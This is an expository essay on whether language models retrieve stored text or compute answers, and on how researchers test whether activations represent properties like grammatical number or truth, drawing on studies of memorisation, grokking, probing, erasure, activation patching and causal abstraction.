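Ned Block imagined a machine that could chat sensibly for an hour without working anything out. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output.

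In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if only one were intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Whether a language model retrieves or computes is a question about its inner workings, whichever view of intelligence is right.

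Yetman collects several descriptions of language models as something like look-up tables. In the best known, from 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues call a model a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words it has observed. Yetman points out that this could mean only that a model combines tokens according to how they occur together in text, which is an undisputed description of its task. It could instead mean that the model draws its output from a stored table, which is a claim about how it performs the task and may be false.

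The second claim implies that a network should fail on any input that its training didn't cover. The cognitive scientists Gallistel and King wrote in 2009 that look-up tables "only give back what has been already put in". For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. They thought that neural networks in general work like this, and that experience merely rewires a network into a new table.

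A complete table for a language model would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts of just 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20}\times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}$$

Nearly all possible sequences of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, a complete table would have to list 10²⁰ contexts. The retrieval hypothesis is therefore plausible only if a model stores part of the table and has some way of handling contexts that aren't in it.

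### How much can a model memorise?

Language models store some text word for word. Millière and Buckner cite studies that found verbatim memorisation and others that found models producing text that was not in their training text. According to work that Yetman cites, memorisation is more common in larger models and for passages that occur often in the training text.

Measuring how much of a model's success this explains is harder, because a correct output may be either stored or computed. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can do better than chance only by storing the data. Each sequence had 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The team measured how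 many fewer bits were needed to encode the data using each model's predictions. As they added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each of the model's parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used to store data.

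Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, which is far too little to keep the text. This estimate extrapolates from the random-sequence experiments, whose models had at most 20 million parameters. The 3.6-bit figure is also a lower bound, since a better training method might store more. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li was about 2 bits per parameter. But even if the 3.6-bit figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the model still couldn't store all its training text.

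The team then trained models on carefully deduplicated real text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. Models trained on large sets still completed a few, but at almost the same rate as passages outside the training set, so those successes must be due to the passages' predictability rather than storage. The result doesn't apply to the famous speeches and standard licences that appear many times in commercial training sets, because repetition gives a model more chances to store a passage and makes storing it reduce the training loss more.

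### Colours in the wrong place

A limit on storage shows that a model must do something other than retrieve stored text for most inputs, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a test in which stored answers would be useless. They tested GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters that is now several generations old, and four smaller GPT-2 models.

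Computers describe a colour by three numbers, its amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 0, 0) is red. Patel and Pavlick took 367 named colours and put 63 of them, with their codes, into a prompt. These were the three primary and three secondary colours, plus 57 from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colours from outside that region. GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, since tables of colour codes are common on the web, so the researchers also rotated the whole space. Each name then went with a wrong code, but the colours kept their distances from one another. The researchers compare this to telling someone lost in the woods that east is north. The person will conclude that west is south, because they rely on the relation between the directions. In a third version, the researchers shuffled the names at random, which also destroyed the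 relations between the colours.

| GPT-3's accuracy | True codes | Rotated codes | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| One of three answers correct | 34% | 36% | 13% |

Rotation made little difference, even though a stored list of codes would not have helped in the rotated version. The largest GPT-2 model scored between 16% and 19% in all three versions when allowed three answers, so the ability appeared only in the much larger model.

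The experiment rules out one kind of look-up, but its scoring could also reward copying from the prompt. It accepted any part of the correct name, so "blue" counted as correct for navy blue, and blue was in every prompt as a primary colour. A program that copied the name of the nearest colour in the prompt would have scored some points with both the true and the rotated codes, and fewer with shuffled names. Patel and Pavlick report that when they required the exact name, scores fell but the pattern stayed the same. Copying can't explain that, because the exact names of the test colours weren't in the prompt. GPT-3 seems to have used some of what it had learned from text about how colour names relate to one another, though it was still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

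### A network that learns to add

Researchers have watched a much smaller network shift from retrieving answers to computing them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Each number was a token with an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes just before 51.

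The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". The network could then answer nearly all 12,769 pairs, although it had been trained on fewer than a third of them.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did this. Its embeddings place the 113 numbers around a circle, so that each number $a$ corresponds to an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is the number of steps round the circle from one number to the next. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of the angle. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine the two numbers using the school formula

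$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the matching one for sines, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers. This adds the angles, and an angle that passes a full turn wraps round just as the sum does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the method with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is greatest when $c$ is the correct sum.

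A single circle isn't enough to pick out the right answer, because some wrong answers score almost as well. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, if all five circles count equally, three of the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
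| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle 45 is nearly indistinguishable from 37, but the second puts it on the opposite side.

The team also tested this account of the network by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them slightly better. These results make the account more convincing than patterns in the weights alone would, since an ingenious observer can find patterns in many things.

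To find out what had happened during training, the team also deleted the five frequencies from the output of earlier versions of the network and checked the predictions for the training pairs. If the network had stored an answer, deleting a few frequencies should do little harm to its prediction, because stored answers are spread across all the frequencies.

| Passes through the data | What the tests indicate | Training pairs | Other pairs |
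|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises; the five frequencies play no part | Become correct | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies on the five frequencies more and more | Correct | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers disappear | Correct | Become correct |

In its summary of the work, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the network was already learning to compute in the middle period, but the remaining stored answers interfered with the result. The stored answers eventually disappeared because training also penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller ones. Without that penalty or a similar constraint, the network never switched from stored answers to computed ones.

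This is close to an experimental version of Block's point. Someone who tested the network only on its training pairs would have found perfect answers after both 1,400 and 14,000 passes, even though the network was retrieving the answers at the earlier stage and computing them at the later one. Unlike Block's two systems, the network at these two stages would respond differently to other questions, so we can tell the stages apart by their behaviour.

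Later work suggests that networks don't always memorise answers before they learn to compute them. Morris and colleagues proposed that models start to generalise when their storage is full. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the possible pairs in modular division. For the modulus 113, storing the training answers would take about 43,000 bits. These models held only 0.785 bits per parameter, far below the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found in a different set-up, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to store the answers. Some slightly smaller models learned to divide almost perfectly, which suggests that they never stored all the answers. This isn't conclusive, because the margin is small and the capacity is an estimate. More surprisingly, somewhat larger models with plenty of room to memorise also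 learned the rule without memorising first. Only models larger than these memorised before they generalised. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and finding the rule, in which the time needed to memorise falls more steeply as models get bigger.

Networks at first seemed to need a messier method for multiplication modulo 113 than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to researchers' use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. For example, modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, and 2 + 3 = 5, so their product is the fifth power, which is also 5. A model may therefore be computing its answers rather than looking them up, even if nobody has found its algorithm.

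These networks are all tiny, and each does only one task. They are evidence that training a transformer to predict answers can produce an algorithm, but not that a chatbot uses one for any particular question. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models perform harder tasks with many more circuits.

### Approximate retrieval

A model could retrieve stored text without finding an exact match for its input. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as approximate retrieval, and Walid Saba has compared them to fuzzy hash tables, which group similar inputs together and give them similar outputs. Yetman illustrates the idea with a machine that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "kitten" under *ki, it, tt, te, en*, with the translation *chaton*. It has no entry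 for "kitty", but *ki, it* and *tt* match, so the machine correctly outputs *chaton*.

Yetman replies that such a machine isn't an alternative to representation, because the groups it sorts its inputs into are learned representations of the inputs' features. Approximate retrieval would then be one way representation works.

This makes the conditions for representation rather easy to meet. An exact table must also compare each input with its stored entries, so if comparison with a stored pattern were enough, Block's machine would have representations too. Yetman could answer that his conditions require robust behaviour, and an exact table fails when the input changes slightly. But he also says that what counts as robust depends on the task and the environment, with no hard, universal limit. The difference between a table and a system with representations is then a matter of degree, and showing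 that a model has representations in this sense may show only that it groups similar strings.

The example also suggests that such representations would be about spelling. Given "kitchen", the machine would find *ki*, *it* and *en* and output *chaton* again. If its internal state represents a young cat, it has misrepresented a kitchen. But if the state represents letter pairs, as Yetman's description implies, it is accurate and the translation is wrong for another reason. His reply therefore counts against the claim that approximate retrieval excludes representation altogether, but it supports attributing only representations of spelling to the machine.

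Millière and Buckner describe a more careful form of the sceptical position, on which models succeed by interpolating between memorised examples, so they do well on inputs that resemble their training data and fail on those that don't. Some evidence supports this, since a trivial change in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse. But the position depends on what "resemble" means. In the adding network, the labels of the numbers didn't resemble one another in any useful way. Training had to place the numbers around circles before 50 was near 51 in any sense, and that arrangement is most of what the network learned. The result can be called interpolation, but that leaves out how the network learned the arrangement, which is what needs explaining. For a language model, we would need to know whether it treats two inputs as similar because of their spelling, their grammar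 or what they describe.

### A blurry JPEG

In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. A JPEG image file saves space by discarding detail, and the program that displays it fills the gaps with a plausible guess. Chiang argued that a model similarly keeps an approximation of its training text, and that its paraphrases look like understanding because they aren't exact quotations.

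The comparison has a precise basis, because prediction and compression are closely related. A standard coding method uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a token to which the model gave probability $p$. In the textbook example, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", so encoding the word takes about 1.2 bits. Without a prediction, it would take 15.6 bits to pick the word out of 50,000 equally likely tokens. Higher probabilities for the tokens that actually occur mean fewer bits, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

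But when data follow a rule, the best way to compress them is to find the rule, which reproduces them without blurring. For example, a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits per answer. A short program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when the sum is 113 or more reproduces the whole table exactly. Chiang's comparison fits facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of minor officials, where a model without the capacity to store them can only guess.

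Yetman gives Chiang the same reply he gives the defenders of approximate retrieval. He argues that compression is a way for a model to form representations rather than an alternative to them. But compression yields a representation only if the system then uses the compressed state in a way that fits its content. A JPEG is highly compressed, yet like any photograph on a disk, it represents nothing to the computer that stores it. The adding network uses its circles in this way, but we have to settle case by case whether a language model does the same.

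### Are facts in the weights stored data?

A model can correctly complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the answer must depend on the weights. The weights might contain it as stored data or as a representation, or they might only dispose the model to produce certain activations when prompted.

Much of the discussion concerns the feed-forward step. With two trained matrices and the rule that sets negative numbers to zero, it computes

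$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \max(0,\ \mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, each $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a row of the first matrix, each $b_i$ is a trained number and each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a column of the second matrix. This looks like a memory. Each $\mathbf{k}_i$ acts as a key, and the better it matches the activation, the more of the value $\mathbf{v}_i$ the step adds. The toy model of "The river bank" fits the description. Its first key and value are both (1, 0, 0), with $b$ equal to −2, so the activation (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) matches with a strength of 0.5 and the step adds (0.5, 0, 0).

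Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a language model's feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, after finding that the keys responded to recognisable patterns in the training text. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed one feed-forward matrix in a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Roi Cohen and colleagues later found that such edits often failed to change other facts that depend on the edited one.

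The formula alone doesn't show that the weights store facts, because every feed-forward step of this type has that form, including the one that helps the adding network do its calculation. The editing results are better evidence, because they show that a particular fact can depend on particular weights. To that extent, "stored data" is a reasonable description. But the weights contain values that combine with any others the same activation brings in to push that activation in some direction, rather than a sentence about the tower that the model could read back.

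Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for representations in the activations, which they contrast with the more permanent weights that "encode the model's learned knowledge". One could extend this to the view that weights are only dispositions. A person in dreamless sleep may know where the Eiffel Tower is only in the sense that they would think of Paris if woken and asked. Yetman, however, allows that a series of weights could itself be the vehicle of a representation.

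Whether weights store a representation probably depends on which weights they are. The adding network's embedding table is part of its weights, and it keeps the 113 numbers arranged around circles between calculations. Relations among the rows match relations among the numbers, and the network depends on this match. If someone replaced the row for 50 with the row for 51, the network's answer should be off by one whenever it adds 50 to another number. This makes the table a good candidate for a stored representation. The weights that combine the two angles are more like a skill, since they determine what the network does with the numbers and don't stand for any of them.

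Weights that link the Eiffel Tower to Paris are harder to classify. If they held a representation that the rest of the model could use, editing them to place the tower in Rome should also change the model's answers about which country the tower is in and which river flows nearby. Such edits often fail to spread this way, which suggests something closer to a disposition to give certain answers. This evidence isn't decisive, because people also fail to draw conclusions from what they have just learned, as when someone who knows that a friend has moved to Tokyo still calls in the middle of the friend's night.

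## How can one test whether an activation represents something?

Editing a model's weights, as Meng and colleagues did with the Eiffel Tower, tests what the model has stored. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it represents something about the sentence it is processing. Grammatical number is a good test case because a word is usually either singular or plural, and people rarely disagree about which.

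Suppose a model has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts the next word. The verb should be "are" because the subject is "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. If the model reliably gets such verbs right, its output must depend on something that correlates with whether the subject is singular or plural. One hypothesis is that an activation represents the subject as plural. Harding turns her three criteria (information, use and misrepresentation) into experiments that could support or undermine such a hypothesis.

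| Step | In the example | Criterion | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe and test it on new sentences | Can it read "plural" from the activation at "keys"? | Information | Whether the model uses the information |
| Erase the number information | Does the model lose its preference for "are"? | Use | Whether the erasure damaged something else |
| Change plural to singular | Does the model switch to "is"? | Use | Whether the change worked by a route the model normally uses |
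| When the verb is wrong, read the activation and correct it | Does the probe read "singular", and does the correction bring back "are"? | Misrepresentation | Whether the activation was about the subject's number at all |

### Reading number with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. They run many sentences through the model, record the activation at each subject, and label it singular or plural. A linear probe, the kind used by Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, then computes

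$$p(\text{plural}\mid\mathbf{r}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{r} + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the activation, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a trained vector of the same length and $b$ is a trained number. The function σ squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose activations have three components and training produces $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ = (1, 1, 0) and $b$ = 0. If the activation at "keys" is (2, 1, 3), the score is 3 and the probability of "plural" is 0.95. If the activation at "key" is (−1, −2, 3), the score is −3 and the probability is 0.05.

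The researchers then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. Harding explains why success on these sentences is evidence that the activations carry information about the subject's number. The probe's loss on each sentence is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and its average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about number that remains once the activation is known. If half the subjects are plural and the loss on new sentences averages 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A better probe might find more, so a poor result doesn't prove that the information is missing.

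The new sentences should also contain new words. Most English plurals end in "s", so a probe trained on "keys" and "cabinets" might learn to detect that ending. It would then classify "bus" as plural and "children" as singular.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A flexible enough probe could learn to sort nouns with little help from the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several ways to check for this. The best known is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. In our example, researchers would toss a coin for each noun to label it A or B, and the noun would keep that label in every sentence. "Keys" and "key" might both get A, and "cabinet" B. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so a probe can reproduce them only by memorising the list.

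Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Suppose a linear probe gets 96% of the real labels right and 60% of the arbitrary ones, while a more complex probe gets 98% and 95%. The linear probe's selectivity is 36 points and the complex probe's is 3, even though the complex probe is slightly more accurate on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be selective and non-linear ones much less so. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of single words and that it's less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences.

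Researchers also train the same kind of probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which such probes did surprisingly well. That makes sense for a property like grammatical number, because a random embedding still differs from one word to the next, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to plural nouns. For other properties, probes can do much worse on an untrained network than on a trained one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All four probes scored 1.0 on the trained model, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the team randomised its weights.

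The information criterion is so weak that even the untrained network meets it. The network's activations carry information about grammatical number because they identify the word, but a token ID does too. A probe that does no better on the trained model than on the untrained one has found nothing that the model learned.

Harding restricts which probes count. She treats a probe as a stand-in for the way the rest of the model might decode the activation, so it shouldn't be able to do anything the rest of the model couldn't. If the later part of the model were linear, only linear probes would qualify. She would also limit a probe's size and, among equally successful probes, keep the simplest. She regards the exact limits as an open problem. The later layers of a transformer aren't linear as a whole, but each begins by multiplying activations by trained matrices, which is a reason to try linear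 probes first. A researcher who only wants to find the layers where number is easiest to read can use a simple probe without assuming that the model decodes number the way the probe does.

### Erasing number

Even a well-chosen probe shows only that the information is available. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove it and see what happens to the verb. With a linear probe, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

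$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\boldsymbol{\theta}\|^2}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

In the toy case $\|\boldsymbol{\theta}\|^2$ is 1² + 1² = 2, so we subtract 1.5 × (1, 1, 0) from the activation for "keys" and get (0.5, −0.5, 3). The same rule gives the same activation for "key", and the probe now assigns each word a probability of 0.5. In a real model, other directions usually encode grammatical number too, so researchers train a new probe on what is left, erase its direction, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

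Lasri and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. BERT has 12 layers, and each activation consists of 768 numbers. The team hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and counted an answer as correct if BERT gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. They erased grammatical number in one layer at a time, either at the subject or at the position of the hidden verb.

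| Layer | Accuracy lost by erasing number at the subject | Accuracy lost by erasing number at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

In these layers, erasing an equal number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point. BERT therefore seems to use information about grammatical number at the subject's position in the early layers and at the verb's position in the late ones, with the transfer largely finished by layer 8. Most of the information reached the verb indirectly, through other positions. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10%, but when they stopped every position from doing so, it fell by up to about 40%.

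Erasing the subject's number in layers 9 to 11 made no difference to the verb (the zeros in the subject column), even though a linear probe could still read the number almost perfectly in those layers. A researcher who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that these activations represent number for this task, but they fail the use criterion.

BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verbs' number directions from a noun did no harm, and neither did erasing the nouns' number directions from a verb. In the lowest layer, a probe trained on nouns systematically gave the wrong answer for verbs. Lasri and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some words, such as "hit", are both singular nouns and plural verbs. It may also be because a final "s" usually marks a plural noun but a singular verb. Either explanation would mean that probes on the early layers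 were detecting the form of the word more than its number.

BERT is a small, early model, so we can't infer from these findings how current models handle number. The method also has limits that apply beyond BERT. Harding points out that erasing every linear trace of a property can leave non-linear traces, which a more complex probe can still read. If the verb doesn't change after an erasure, the model may be using those traces, or a backup mechanism may have taken over.

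A change in the verb is also ambiguous, because one activation carries information about many properties. Suppose later layers of the toy model use the direction (1, 0, 1) to identify which noun is the subject. The erasure lowers the score for "keys" along that direction from 5 to 3.5. If the model can then no longer identify the subject, it may give "is" and "are" similar probabilities, as it would if the erasure had removed only information about number. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the erasure. Researchers can't check every property, but they can check those that could plausibly explain the change in the verb instead, and compare the damage with that done by random changes of the same size. If two properties can't be separated at all, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activation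 represents.

### Changing plural to singular

Changing an activation from plural to singular is a stronger test than erasure, because it should cause a particular mistake rather than just make the model worse, and a particular mistake is harder to produce by accident. In the toy case, we can subtract twice as much along the probe's direction as we did for erasure, which turns "keys" from (2, 1, 3) into (−1, −2, 3), the activation for "key". The model should then give "is" a higher probability than "are", while its other predictions, such as those about what the keys are made of, should stay much the same.

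Researchers often take the replacement activation from another sentence, a method called activation patching. They run the model on "The key to the cabinet", save the activation at "key", and insert it at "keys" while the model processes the original sentence. Patching at the subject in the first layers is almost the same as changing the word in the input. The middle layers are the most informative, as with the ambiguous words that Scott and colleagues tested, especially if the researcher patches only the number direction.

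Harding raises two further problems with patching. Patching requires pairs of sentences that differ in only one property, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple grammatical cases. It also assumes that the activation from the other sentence is correct, although the test is partly meant to establish whether activations can be incorrect.

Patching part of an activation can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, though later layers would favour "are" if it became positive. A researcher patches the direction (1, 1) from a plural sentence, whose activation is (1, 0), into a singular one, whose activation is (−1, 0). The scores along that direction are 1 and −1, so the patch adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The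 second number is now positive, so the model switches to "are", just as the hypothesis predicted. But on ordinary text the model uses neither number to choose its verbs and relies on some other route.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" of this sort in 2024, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply disputing their arguments. Whoever is right, there are ways to detect the problem in a given case. Here, a researcher should be suspicious because patching either number alone would have had no effect, and because the second number is 1, a value it never takes on ordinary text.

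### When the model gets the verb wrong

To test for misrepresentation, researchers need cases where the model makes a mistake. Suppose it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Researchers apply the probe to an activation that, according to the earlier tests, the model uses to choose the verb. If the probe's output is "plural", the activation was right and the mistake arose elsewhere. If the probe gives a probability near 0.5, the activation contains little information about number in this sentence, so the information is missing rather than wrong. Only a confident output of "singular" suggests that the model misrepresented the subject.

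The researchers then correct the activation. One method, which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used in 2018, moves it in small steps that reduce the probe's loss for the true label. For a linear probe and the label "plural", each step is

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\,(1-p)\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

where $p$ is the probability the probe currently gives to "plural" and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the activation is (−1, 0, 3), the toy probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.27. One step with $\alpha$ = 1 adds 0.73 × (1, 1, 0) and raises the probability to 0.61. On Harding's definition, the activation misrepresented the subject's number if such a correction, with other properties left alone, improves the model's output. Here that means raising the probability of "are".

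That result would be weak evidence if the same push raised the probability of "are" in every sentence, whatever the subject. It would confirm that the model uses the direction, but not that a wrong value there had caused this error. The evidence would be stronger if the probe tended to read the wrong number in the sentences where the verb is wrong and the right number elsewhere, and if random pushes of the same length failed to repair the verb.

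If a probe reads "singular" from an activation after "The keys to the cabinet", the activation is wrong only if it is supposed to represent the number of the subject. If it represents the number of the nearest noun, it is correct, and the model's mistake was to rely on it. Researchers can test this by adding sentences such as "The key to the cabinets", where the two nouns also differ in number. If the activation nearly always matches the subject, it probably doesn't represent the number of the nearest noun. But it could still represent the number of whichever noun the model has treated as the subject, in which case it is never wrong. No probe can decide between this description and the "real subject" one, because both fit the same readings. Choosing between them requires a theory of content. Teleosemantics, for example, favours the real subject, because training rewarded predictions that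 agreed with it.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe can pass an ordinary test on new material and still have learned the wrong property. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a clear case. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had earlier trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. They used statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a topic absent from its training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and got generally good results. They then added "not" to some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

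| Layer | Scientific facts | The same kind of facts, negated | Negated facts, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 (last) | 83% | 41% | 53% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Five of six such tests, across the facts and a second topic, companies, gave scores below that. The last column shows probes whose training included both the original facts and negated statements about companies. These probes scored only slightly better than guessing.

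A score of 37% shows that the probe was tracking something, since chance would give about 50%. It may have tracked whether the words in a statement belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, with or without "not", so such a probe would classify both the statement and its negation as true. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude more cautiously that the probes had found some feature that goes along with truth in the training statements but not in general. Similarly, a probe trained to identify plural nouns might detect only a final "s" if its training data included no plurals like "children".

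Later studies dispute how far the failure extends. Bao and colleagues attribute it more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This supports their view, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier, designed to handle negation, that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

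A probe's results also depend on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. But on negated statements, the probes between layers 4 and 10 scored an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers did well on both kinds. Poulis and colleagues infer that early probes may pick up surface features, and that the model separates truth from the presence of "not" only in later layers.

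This can't be the whole explanation of the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine layers of their model. The older model's weakness may explain it better. Either way, accuracy on the original statements was high, and the problem appeared only when someone tested sentences in which truth didn't coincide with the features that usually accompany it.

### Can one find any algorithm in any network?

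An intervention tests whether the model's behaviour changes as a hypothesis about its activations predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test doesn't protect researchers from over-interpretation if they may use any mapping they like between activations and what the activations supposedly represent.

One method is called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm for a task, with a variable such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and then looks for a mapping that converts each activation into a new list of numbers, some of which correspond to that variable. To test the match, the researcher swaps those numbers between two inputs, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm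 predicts.

The team proved that if the mapping can be as complex as one likes, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, given four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

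Roughly, the second condition lets the mapping identify which inputs contributed to a swap, and the third lets it choose an activation that produces the required answer. The mapping then carries out all of the algorithm except the last step, which is left to the network.

In practice, the mappings worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia family of language models and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Of the four model sizes they discuss, only the two larger ones learned the task. But with a non-linear mapping, itself a small neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The proof guarantees that a mapping exists, but a search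 can still fail to find it. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50% with every type of mapping, probably because the mapping was too small.

This revives the worry that an interpreter can find any content anywhere. For the warming stone, the answer was that a real match must also cover what would have happened with other inputs. Sutter and colleagues' mappings meet a requirement of this kind, since they predict the effects of interventions, but they also match an algorithm to a model with random weights. The requirement is therefore not enough unless there is also a limit on how much of the computation the mapping itself may perform.

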